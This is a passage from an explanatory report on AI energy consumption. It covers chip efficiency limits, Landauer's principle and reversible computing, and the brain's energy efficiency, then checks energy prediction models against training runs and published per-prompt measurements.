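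*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adopts the limit of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, and warns that progress may hit other obstacles first. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the floor for CMOS much higher, at around 100 femtojoules (10^-13 J) per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, although their figure is 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits. A floor of 100 femtojoules can't be right for 4-bit numbers, because Rubin's specifications already imply about 51 femtojoules per FLOP at that precision. At 16 bits, the B200 uses about four times as much energy per operation as the 100-femtojoule floor, and about 130 times as much as Ho and colleagues' figure.

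If chips improve by 34 to 40 per cent a year, they would reach Ho and colleagues' limit around 2040. With today's utilisation and overheads, the fleet in the running example would then draw about 3.4 MW.

*AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research roadmap, sets a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient in ten years, which requires efficiency to double every year. Hardware improving at 40 per cent a year would become about 29 times more efficient in that time, and better software or new kinds of chip would have to supply the rest of the gain.

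### Neuromorphic, analogue and optical chips

Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to chips that work in fundamentally different ways. Some avoid the energy needed to move data by computing inside the memory, and others represent numbers as currents or light instead of bits. The improvements measured so far are much smaller than the hundredfold or more that enthusiasts often promise. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for such devices, which is 100 to 10,000 times less than today's complete systems use.

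In 2023 IBM researchers reported in *Nature* on an analogue chip that stores weights as the electrical conductance of tiny memory cells and multiplies by passing current through them. The chip performed up to 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule and transcribed speech almost as accurately as ordinary software. The B200's peak is 9 × 10^12 operations per joule at 4 bits, so the analogue chip's advantage over a good digital chip is small. The speech model had about 45 million weights, about 20,000 times fewer than the running example.

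Optical computing is at a similar stage. In 2025, Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that multiplies with light and runs standard image and language models. It did 65.5 × 10^12 operations a second at roughly 16-bit precision on about 80 W, or 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, a little over half the H100's peak efficiency. Such machines use much of their energy to convert numbers between electrical and optical form.

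Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain. IBM's NorthPole keeps all its weights next to the circuits that use them, though it does ordinary digital arithmetic. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 of these chips, producing 28,356 tokens a second on 672 W, and reported 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a graphics chip. But the graphics chip was set up to reply as fast as possible, so few requests shared each read from memory. NorthPole did about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP of useful work per joule, which a B200 serving many users at once should easily beat. Each NorthPole chip also holds only about 200 megabytes, so the running example would need around 5,000 of them just to store its active weights.

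In the cortex-patch simulations described earlier, special-purpose hardware was only about 1.5 times as efficient as a consumer graphics card.

NorthPole has a real advantage for services that need very fast replies, where reading weights from memory uses most of the energy. None of these measurements justifies assuming a higher efficiency for a large model that serves many users, so any such assumption is a guess about future engineering.

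### The running example in watts

At a sustained efficiency of 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the running example needs the following power and energy. We again assume 20 tokens per parameter for training.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2 × 10^12 FLOP ÷ 4.5 × 10^11 | 4.4 J |
| One copy | 4.4 J × 100 tokens a second | 440 W |
| A million copies | 440 W × 10^6 | 440 MW |
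| Training | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4.5 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^14 J, or 74 GWh |
| Training in 90 days | 74 GWh ÷ 2,160 hours | 34 MW |

The fleet would use about 220,000 B200 chips and as much electricity as 370,000 American households. This is large but not unprecedented. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that Colossus, a computer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, already needed 300 MW in March 2025.

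One copy draws as much power as 22 human brains at 20 W each, but it writes 30 times as fast as a person talks, so it uses about 6 J per word. A person talking at 150 words a minute uses about 8 J of brain energy per word, so by this crude measure the two are about equally efficient.

Two choices from the last section could raise these figures considerably. At 400 training tokens per parameter, training would take about 1,500 GWh, an average of nearly 700 MW over 90 days. If each copy read ten new tokens for every one it wrote, the fleet would need 4.8 GW at the same efficiency.

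## What is the least energy that physics allows?

The running example draws 440 MW, or 4.4 J per token. If conventional chips reached the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the same fleet would need about 3.4 MW. Thermodynamics sets a far lower minimum, which applies to every kind of computer, but only when the computer erases information.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out this minimum in 1961. One way to derive it is to store a bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box with a partition across the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule to the left side, whichever side it started on. We can do this by removing the partition, which lets the molecule wander through the whole box, and then slowly pushing in a piston from the right until only the left half remains.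 A single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Halving the volume therefore takes

work = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The gas stays at the same temperature, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K it comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 J.

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) gives the general argument, of which the box is one example. The laws of motion never turn two different microscopic states into the same one. If a computer turns both 0 and 1 into 0, its surroundings must therefore end up in different microscopic states depending on the starting value. Their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, which usually means they absorb kT ln 2 of heat.

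The limit applies to any step that leaves the machine in a state it could have reached from more than one earlier state. Overwriting a memory cell is such a step, and so is adding 2 and 2 and keeping only the 4, because 1 and 3 would have given the same result. The limit doesn't apply to copying a number into a blank register, since subtracting the original from the copy undoes it. Bennett writes that John von Neumann and other leading physicists believed that every elementary act of handling information required about kT of energy. Under Landauer's principle, destroying information requires a minimum energy, but measuring and copying it do not. The minimum energy for a FLOP therefore depends on how many bits the circuit discards while doing it.

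Some philosophers have disputed the principle. John Earman and John Norton object that it only restates the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett largely agrees, but still finds it useful for explaining which steps of a computation must dissipate energy. Earman and Norton also described a machine that seems to avoid this dissipation by running one of two subroutines, each of them reversible. Bennett replies that when the two paths rejoin, the machine loses the information about which subroutine it ran, and must dissipate energy at that point.

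Experimenters have come close to the limit with plastic beads held by lasers, with superconducting loops and with single-molecule magnets. More recently, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, used the position of a tiny magnetic vortex in a niobium film at 4.2 K. Their apparatus could only push the vortex back and forth continuously, which isn't erasure, so they fitted a simulation to the measurements and calculated that an erasure would take about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations a second. When they pushed the vortex slowly, the measured work fell below the limit. This doesn't contradict the limit, because at those speeds the vortex also hops between its two positions on its own and can't store a bit.

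At 4.2 K the limit is 4 × 10^-23 J, so five times the limit is less than a tenth of the minimum at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat into a warm room, and even a perfect one multiplies the energy needed by 300 ÷ 4.2, or about 71, which brings the total back to five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need several times more. Cooling a computer may help for other reasons, but it can't reduce the total below the room-temperature Landauer limit. Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that the refrigerator considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

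### Computing without erasing

Landauer thought that a machine that never erased anything would soon fill its memory with intermediate results. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The machine runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards. This returns the memory used for intermediate results to its starting state, leaving only the input and the answer. The simplest version takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation, and researchers later found ways to trade time against memory.

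Getting the energy saving also requires different circuits. A conventional chip connects each wire suddenly to its full voltage V, which wastes ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. It then dumps the stored charge to ground. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and afterwards returns the charge to the power supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the heat from one gradual rise as

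heat = (RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the path and t is the duration of the rise, which must be much longer than RC. If t is 100 times RC, the loss is a fiftieth of the conventional one. Real circuits also leak for as long as they are switched on, so beyond some point slowing them further uses more energy.

A conventional switch uses about a million times the Landauer limit, but reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, is useful long before circuits get near that limit. Thornton explains that an adiabatic circuit can recover its charge only by retracing its steps, so if it erases a bit, it loses the full CV² instead of kT ln 2.

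*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) states that reversible gates have no fundamental minimum energy, which is true only of gates that run arbitrarily slowly. In *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, Earley (2022) proves that a reversible computer in contact with warm surroundings must release heat per operation in proportion to its speed, because heat keeps knocking it into wrong states and correcting them produces entropy. Avoiding contact with the surroundings would not prevent errors. In an idealised computer made of colliding billiard balls, which needs no such contact, the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would disturb the balls enough to ruin the calculation after about a hundred collisions. In 2011 Bennett considered the study of how much energy error correction requires to be "in its infancy", and Earley's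 bound covers only part of that subject.

The same proof shows that ten times as many processors, each running at a tenth of the speed, do the same work with a tenth of the heat. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) presents this as the reason reversible chips might suit AI, which already splits its work among many processors. In the running example, a hundredfold saving would require 22 million chips instead of 220,000, if we generously assume that a reversible chip at full speed matches a B200. Each copy of the model also has only 10 milliseconds per token and must go through the layers in order. Slower chips could keep up only by dividing each layer into much smaller pieces, and sending data between the pieces also uses energy.

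Working hardware is still far from this. About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. In August 2025 the London company Vaire tested one called Ice River, which combines reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on one chip. It used around 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The computation was very simple. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley, who wrote the 2022 proof, told eeNews Europe that the first chip's logic consisted of shift registers and adders, and that the second would concentrate on better logic. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, thinks Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but the engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava expects the technology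 to take a long time to become mainstream.

Designers also lack software for making such circuits. Thornton's RENESIS, released in August 2026, converts an ordinary circuit design into an adiabatic one and tries to minimise its energy. He suggests using the resulting circuits for highly repetitive work, including the arithmetic in AI accelerators, and doesn't expect them to replace general-purpose processors. None of this yet justifies a lower energy figure for the running example.

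### How close is the brain to the limit?

Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 2.97 × 10^-21 J, so the brain's 20 W is enough for at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives a higher maximum because it uses 1.3 × 10^-21 J per erasure. Multiplying kT by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693) gives this incorrect value, so that is probably how the mistake happened.

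Sandberg divides the erasures among 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each. With the corrected figure, each synapse gets about 8 million erasures a second. Simulating a synapse with the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP a second, so a computer working within the brain's energy budget could erase only seven bits per FLOP. He concludes that synapses are fairly efficient, but this follows only if the brain needs to do the work that the detailed equations describe. Izhikevich's simpler neuron model would allow about 650 erasures per FLOP.

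Sandberg's second estimate starts from the brain's activity instead of its power supply. Small differences grow in a chaotic system, so we gradually lose information about its state, one bit each time the range of states it could be in doubles. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf calculated that a network of very simple model neurons loses about one bit per neuron per spike. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, that is 10^11 bits a second. Erasing bits at that rate takes at least 3 × 10^-10 W at body temperature (Sandberg's smaller value for the limit gives 1.3 × 10^-10 W).

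The two results differ by a factor of nearly 10^11 because they are estimates of different quantities. The first is the most erasures that the brain's energy use would allow. The second is how much information the pattern of spikes loses, and it ignores everything that happens inside the cells, where ions and molecules account for nearly all the energy. The true number of erasures could be almost anywhere between 10^11 and 6.7 × 10^21 a second. Even the lower figure, which Sandberg himself calls a very weak bound, isn't a strict minimum, because chaotic motion doesn't have to give off heat, as with the molecules of a gas in a sealed box.

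There is a separate dispute about whether the brain is near the limit for any practical machine. *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, disagrees. By Meier's figures, a signal arriving at a synapse uses 10^-14 J, more than three million times the Landauer limit, so anyone who thinks the brain is near the practical limit has to explain what the extra energy is for.

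Part of the explanation is reliability. Heat can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(-E/kT), so keeping errors down to one in 10^15 takes a barrier of about 35 kT. A switch that loses this much energy each time it flips uses about 50 times the Landauer limit. Synapses also handle graded signals, whose relative noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of particles involved, so a signal accurate to 1 per cent needs around 10,000 particles. At 50 times the limit for each particle, the total is 1.5 × 10^-15 J, within a factor of seven of Meier's figure.

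The main reply is that using a high barrier doesn't have to release much heat. A machine can lower the barrier, move the bit, raise the barrier again and recover most of the energy, so a slow erasure can be reliable and still release close to kT ln 2 of heat. It's also doubtful that synapses are precise, since many often fail to respond to a spike.

The other part of the argument is about wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on reliably. If each segment uses 50 times the Landauer limit, sending a bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 J. A real millimetre of on-chip wire, with a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads and a signal of 0.7 V, uses about 10^-13 J. The two figures are close, which makes the model look convincing.

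However, the energy a real wire uses depends on its voltage, which engineers chose for other reasons. Thermal noise on that millimetre of wire is only about 0.14 millivolts. A 10-millivolt signal would stand out from it and use 5,000 times less energy, and light in a glass fibre can carry a signal for kilometres with little loss. Cannell's side can fairly reply that sensitive receivers and light sources also need energy and space. But axons don't look optimal either. *Energetics of the brain and AI* quotes about 5 nanojoules to send a spike along a centimetre of axon without an insulating sheath, roughly 5,000 times what the chip wire needs to send a bit that far, although thin axons use less.

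The critics have the stronger argument about physics, because no thermodynamic law requires 10^-14 J for a synaptic signal. Cannell's claim is more plausible if limited to machines that work at body temperature, switch irreversibly and send signals through salty water.

### Can physics put a price on intelligence?

A minimum energy for intelligence itself would be more useful than one for bits, because it would apply to any design. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive one. Intelligence, I, is a weighted score on a set of tasks. The system performs N irreversible operations in a time τ, and its hardware uses F times the Landauer minimum for them. Perrier then assumes that I can be at most αN, where α is a constant, and gets

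power ÷ intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (ατ)

The algebra is simple and correct, but the bound depends on α, the most intelligence that one erasure can provide. Perrier assumes that this constant exists but gives no value for it, so the bound can't be used to calculate a minimum number of watts. Perrier argues that planning requires irreversible steps, because it merges possible futures and overwrites memories. But Bennett's method of running a calculation backwards works for planning programs too. If a system can get the same score with a thousandth of the erasures, α has to be a thousand times larger, and we know of no upper limit to it. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the link between intelligence and irreversibility holds.

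Perrier's Theorem 2 has a more basic problem. It states that, with probability at least 1 - δ,

I/P ≤ (1/τ) × [log(1/p) - K(x|y)] + log(1/δ)

Here P is power, p is the probability that the system goes from state x to state y, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that reconstructs x from y. The bracket is a number of bits, so dividing it by τ gives bits per second. The last term is a pure number, so we can't add the two. If we measured τ in hours instead of seconds, the first term would become 3,600 times larger and the second wouldn't change, so the bound would depend on the choice of unit. Neither term matches the left side, which is in units of one over watts.

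The proof's premises imply a different result from the printed theorem. If the energy is at least kT ln 2 per erased bit and intelligence is at most α per erased bit, then I/P is at most ατ ÷ (kT ln 2). This is the first bound inverted, with F set to 1. The theorem as printed therefore shouldn't be used in an energy estimate.

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) are more careful, using two separate measures instead of a universal score. One is how many bits a system learns about its environment per joule, and the other is how many bits of control it has over its environment per joule. A machine that reuses its memory and returns to the same condition after each round can learn at most one bit for every kT ln 2 of heat it releases, or about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature.

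Takahashi and Hayashi also show how easily the limit disappears when some of the energy isn't counted. Suppose a machine starts with n blank bits of memory, and we don't count the energy needed to prepare them. The machine can copy n bits of information into them reversibly while releasing arbitrarily little heat, so its bits per joule have no upper limit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask anyone who reports bits per joule to state what the energy boundary includes, the memory's state at the start and end, how finely they measure the information, how long the test lasts and how fast the system runs.

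Their worked example, which compares two small language models from the Pythia family with 410 million and one billion parameters, shows how much these choices matter. The larger model compresses a billion tokens of test text into 4.5 × 10^8 fewer bits and took about 4.4 × 10^9 J more to train, which comes to 0.1 bits per joule. With a test of a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule. The figure is useful for comparing models on the same test, but it doesn't measure how far training is from a physical limit.

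### Why a token seems to cost 5 × 10^19 times the minimum

Litowitz and colleagues compare the energy used per token with the Landauer limit for the information in it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows up to 16.6 bits per token, but the statistics of English suggest only 3 to 5. They use 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10^-20 J. In practice, a token takes 1.8 J, about 5 × 10^19 times as much.

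The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out the computation needed to choose the token, which they estimate at around 10^12 FLOP. An ordinary chip erases many bits per FLOP. The circuit estimates in the last section suggest very roughly 5,000 switching events for a 16-bit multiplication. If each event erases one bit, these erasures account for most of the gap.

| Bits counted as erased | Bits per token | Landauer minimum per token | 1.8 J divided by the minimum |
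|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 12 | 3.4 × 10^-20 J | 5 × 10^19 |
| One per FLOP | 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^-9 J | 6 × 10^8 |
| 5,000 per FLOP | 5 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^-5 J | 1.3 × 10^5 |

The last row is consistent with the range of 10^3 to 10^6 times the Landauer limit that Litowitz and colleagues give for a single logic gate. It reflects how wasteful today's switches are, including the energy used to move data and cool the building. The first row assumes that a perfect machine could produce the token without erasing anything along the way, which a reversible computer could do in principle. The 12 bits are the size of the output, and physics doesn't require the machine to erase even those, since people usually keep the text.

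### Using a floor in an energy estimate

The running example's fleet needs 440 MW. The minimum is 3.4 × 10^-12 W if we count only output bits, 0.6 W if we count one erased bit per FLOP, and 2.9 kW if we count 5,000 erased bits per FLOP.

A floor like this can show that a claim is false. If a company said it could do the fleet's arithmetic on 100 W at room temperature, its chips would have to erase far fewer than 5,000 bits per FLOP or work reversibly. If they did neither, the claim would be false. A claim of 10 MW would easily pass the same test, but that is no evidence that anyone can build the machine.

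The Landauer limit also can't be used to predict how much energy a real system will use. The energy per operation has fallen by around fourteen orders of magnitude since the 1940s, while the limit at room temperature has stayed at 2.9 × 10^-21 J.

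## Do such equations match the energy that real systems use?

Researchers can only test an equation for energy requirements on systems that exist. The easiest test is to predict how much energy a few chips use to run a known model. Predicting the energy use of an unfamiliar model, a whole training run or a commercial service is harder. An existing system can also disprove a claim that something is impossible, if it already does what the equation rules out.

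### Counting events on a chip

Karfakis and colleagues built TokenJoule, the program behind the A100 energy figures used earlier, to predict the energy use of chips that don't exist yet. The user describes a model, the hardware and how to split the model across chips. The program then works out the sequence of calculations on each chip, counts the operations and the bytes moved at each level of memory, and estimates how long everything takes. The additive formula converts these into energy, using figures from published tests that ran simple programs on the A100. Nobody adjusted these figures to fit the energy use of language models.

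Chips have built-in counters that record operations and memory traffic, so Karfakis and colleagues could check their predicted counts separately from their energy predictions. They checked the counts with models of 360 million to 30 billion parameters, during both training and inference. They tested the energy predictions only on A100s, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

| What they compared | Runs | Average error |
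|---|---|---|
| Activity on A100s | 99 | 3.3% |
| Activity on H100s | 52 | 6.6% |
| Energy of inference on one A100 | 84 | 3.4% |
| Energy of training on one A100 | 43 | 4.4% |
| Energy of inference on two to eight A100s | 32 | 6.8% |
| Energy of training on two to eight A100s | 27 | 3.0% |

Checking the counts as well as the total matters because errors in the counts can cancel. If a program counts too many operations and too few bytes, the total can look accurate until someone changes the chip or the workload.

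Karfakis and colleagues found that a crude version of their program predicted main-memory traffic with an error of only 15 per cent because two large mistakes largely offset each other. A chip multiplies large matrices in blocks, and because several blocks need the same inputs, it fetches those inputs repeatedly. Most of the repeated fetches go to a cache on the chip and never reach main memory. The crude version ignored both the repeats and the cache. Adding only the repeats made the program more realistic but raised the error to 263 per cent, because it now counted every repeat as a trip to main memory. Adding the cache as well cut the error to 5 per cent.

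The energy measurements cover only the graphics chips, not the host computers, the external switches between chips or the cooling. The researchers also subtracted the energy that chips used while idle between steps. In a further comparison with 81 measurements from another group, the error was 9.5 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for that group's own program, which the group had calibrated to measured hardware.

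These good results support the additive form of the equation. But the energy values in it came from tests of the same type of chip. A designer has to estimate those values for a chip that doesn't exist, and TokenJoule's prediction can't be more accurate than the estimates.

### Predicting a model that nobody has measured

TokenJoule needs a detailed description of the software and hardware. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, try to do without most of that by fitting one short formula to many models:

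energy per request = a × d²L × n_in + b × dLR × (n_in × n_out + n_out²/2) + (c + h × dL) × n_out

Here d is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), L is its number of layers, and n_in and n_out are the numbers of tokens it reads and writes. R is the size of its record of earlier text, relative to that of a standard design. The four constants a, b, c and h are the same for every model. The term with a is the energy for reading the prompt, and the term with b is the energy for consulting the record of earlier text, which gets longer with every token. The rest of the equation is a fixed amount of energy for each new token.

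The measurements come from 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each running on a single H100. The researchers tried 49 combinations of prompt and answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and sent 1,000 requests for each combination. The formula fitted to all the data has an R² of 0.969 (1 would be a perfect fit) and a mean error of 12.0 per cent.

Those figures measure how well the formula fits the data used to set its constants. To test it on new models, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the constants to the other twelve and predicted the missing one. Accuracy fell only slightly, with R² dropping to 0.944 and the mean error rising to 13.3 per cent. However, twelve of the thirteen models had a relative from the same family in the remaining data, which made the test somewhat easier. The researchers also chose the formula's terms by trying alternatives,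 apparently on the same measurements.

An earlier formula from the same group fits much better. *SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) uses six constants for each model and has a mean error of 1.8 per cent. But these constants include the effects of everything particular to the model, such as its width and number of layers. When the group later used SweetSpot to predict the energy use of a model left out of the fit, the error was 69 per cent. *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, the estimate from operation counts mentioned earlier, had an error of about 20 per cent on its own measurements and 38 per cent in this test. SweetSpot is the better choice for a company that already runs a model and can measure it, but it has no constants for a model that nobody has built.

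The SweetSpot measurements also show that assuming a fixed number of joules per token predicts energy use poorly, with a mean error of 130 per cent. For the average model, the best combination of prompt and answer lengths gave 33 times as many output tokens per joule as the worst on the same chip. The worst was a 4,096-token prompt with a 64-token answer, because the energy for reading the prompt was spread over so few output tokens. The running example's 4.4 J per token therefore can't hold for every request.

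Batch size also affects efficiency. When the researchers reduced the maximum batch from 1,024 requests to 64, the peak efficiency of the smallest Llama model fell from 121 tokens per joule to 49. Neither formula includes batch size, so both apply only to a chip that is about as busy as the one in the experiments.

### What happens outside the measured range

We can check one of SIMPLE's constants against an operation count. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.018 J for each token in the prompt. Reading a token takes about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, which implies that the chip did about 9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, or roughly 64 per cent of the H100's peak efficiency. That is plausible because reading prompts keeps the arithmetic units busy.

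The formula's treatment of width is less convincing. If the width doubles and the number of layers stays the same, the energy for reading a prompt quadruples, so long prompts add the most energy in wide models. This agrees with operation counting, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. But writing a token uses the same weights, so by the same reasoning its fixed energy should also quadruple, and in the formula it only doubles.

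The models in the experiments had widths between 1,536 and 4,096, a range narrow enough for a straight line to fit. At widths above about 6,100, the formula gives less energy for writing a token than for reading one, if we ignore the record of earlier text. For the running example's design, with 128 layers and a width of 25,600, SIMPLE gives 2.8 J for each token the model reads and 0.66 J for each token it writes, although both take 2 × 10^12 FLOP. At the H100's energy per FLOP given earlier, the arithmetic alone would take 1.0 J, which is more than SIMPLE gives for writing a token. A formula's accuracy on models left out of its data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate for a model a hundred times larger.

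Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also use the formula to estimate the energy of AI agents, which work in many steps and send the model a long history at each step. The median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent has a 68,000-token prompt and a 247-token answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, SIMPLE gives 1,788 J for this request, compared with 138 J for one with a 5,000-token prompt and the same answer length. The agent's request takes 13 times as much energy because the energy for reading the prompt and consulting the record, which together account for nearly all of the total, grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

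In the Copilot data, the operator already had stored results for about 63,000 of the 68,000 tokens. Reusing them lowers the energy to 669 J, or 4.8 times the ordinary request. It doesn't fall further because the model still has to read the results for all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one.

The figure of 13 is a prediction, and the prompts in the experiments were at most 4,096 tokens long. It is probably too low. SIMPLE leaves out the work of comparing the prompt's tokens with each other, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. By the researchers' own operation count, the comparisons add about a fifth to the rest of the arithmetic at 4,096 tokens, but at 68,000 tokens they take about three times as much arithmetic as everything else. (Efficient software can skip about half of them.)

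The ordinary request in this comparison is also unusually long. The researchers quote median conversation requests of 750 to 1,050 tokens read and 80 to 105 written. For 1,000 tokens read and 100 written, the formula gives about 24 J. The agent's request would take about 75 times as much energy as that, or 28 times with stored results.

### Training runs

The 6ND rule gives the number of operations in a training run, and assumptions about the chips convert that number into energy. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the run needs 27 million chip-hours. At the chip's rated power of 700 W, that comes to about 19 GWh.

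Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for this model. At 700 W per chip, that is about 22 GWh, so the prediction is 14 per cent too low.

This comparison tests only whether 40 per cent was a good guess for utilisation, and the reported chip-hours imply about 35 per cent. It does not test the energy prediction, because nobody measured any energy. Both figures use 700 W per chip, so the power cancels when we compare them. If the chips really drew an average of 500 W, both energy figures would be far too high but would still agree.

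The same calculation works for newer models whose developers have published chip-hours. The table uses 700 W throughout and measures utilisation against the chips' 16-bit peak.

| Model | Training computation | Predicted at 40% utilisation | Reported chip-hours × 700 W | Utilisation implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 19 GWh | 22 GWh | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 GWh | 1.9 GWh | 35% |
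| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 GWh | 3.5 GWh | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 GWh | 1.7 GWh | 27% |

All four predictions are too low, the worst by 43 per cent. The three newer models are mixtures of experts, which make it harder to keep the chips busy because data has to travel between chips to reach the right expert. The agreement for DeepSeek-V3 is partly luck. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high, so an estimator who knew this and assumed 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak would have predicted only 0.8 GWh.

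The gap is bigger for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an estimate of 1,287 MWh for training it. Applying the 6ND rule to 300 billion tokens, with the V100 chips of the time at 40 per cent utilisation and a rated 300 W, gives about 525 MWh. The quoted estimate is also calculated from chip-hours, but it is 2.5 times as high because it assumes utilisation of around 20 per cent and includes the servers and the building.

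The figures in the table also exclude the electricity used by the servers and the building. Including it could bring Llama 3.1's total to about 40 GWh if everything ran at maximum power, though chips usually draw less than their rating. A proper test would compare the prediction with metered electricity for the whole run, but the developers of these models published only chip-hours.

### Energy per prompt

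Elsworth and colleagues based their May 2025 figure of 0.24 Wh per median Gemini prompt on measured electricity use. They recorded the power going into Google's AI servers for a day or longer, added the building's overhead and divided by the number of prompts.

They also list earlier predictions for other chatbots. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated around 3 Wh for a prompt to GPT-3.5. EcoLogits, a calculator for the environmental effects of AI, gave 1.8 to 7 Wh for a reply of only 50 tokens. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh for ChatGPT was much closer to Google's result.

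The higher estimates may have been reasonable when people made them. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year before the measurement, mostly because of better models, so the same measurement in May 2024 would have given about 8 Wh. A prediction of a chatbot's energy use therefore needs to specify a date as well as the number of parameters.

Epoch AI's close match is weak evidence for its method. It assumed 10^11 active parameters and 500 tokens of output, or 10^14 FLOP per reply, and Google publishes neither number for Gemini. Many other combinations of inputs would give a result near 0.24 Wh. If we keep Epoch AI's 10^14 FLOP but use the running example's sustained efficiency of 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, we get 0.06 Wh, a quarter of Google's figure. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach only 10 per cent of their peak speed during inference,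 while the running example assumes 40 per cent. If Epoch AI's guess about computation is roughly right for Gemini, 40 per cent is optimistic, and the fleet could need closer to 1.7 GW than 440 MW. But Gemini may do four times as much computation per prompt as Epoch AI assumed.

The meaning of "median" here also limits the comparison. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind Gemini by their average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt, and report that model's average. They do this because a few models with long answers or little traffic use a disproportionate amount of energy. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would therefore probably underestimate Gemini's total consumption. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google doesn't precisely define a prompt.

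Measurements of the same model can disagree almost as much as predictions do. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B, which imply about 0.28 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. The benchmarks differ in how many requests they process together and in which equipment they count. Google's figure falls from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh if the company counts only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres.

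Companies have been slow to add to this evidence. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compared chatbots in October 2026 and still relied on the 2025 figures from Google, Altman and Epoch AI. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with indirect estimates. In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, which measures the energy use of open models on known hardware and uses those that behave most like a closed model to estimate that model's energy use. Johnson uses a formula based on the number of tokens and the square root of the model's size, and reports an error of about 40 per cent in early checks on an open model. Predictions from either method can't replace measurements.

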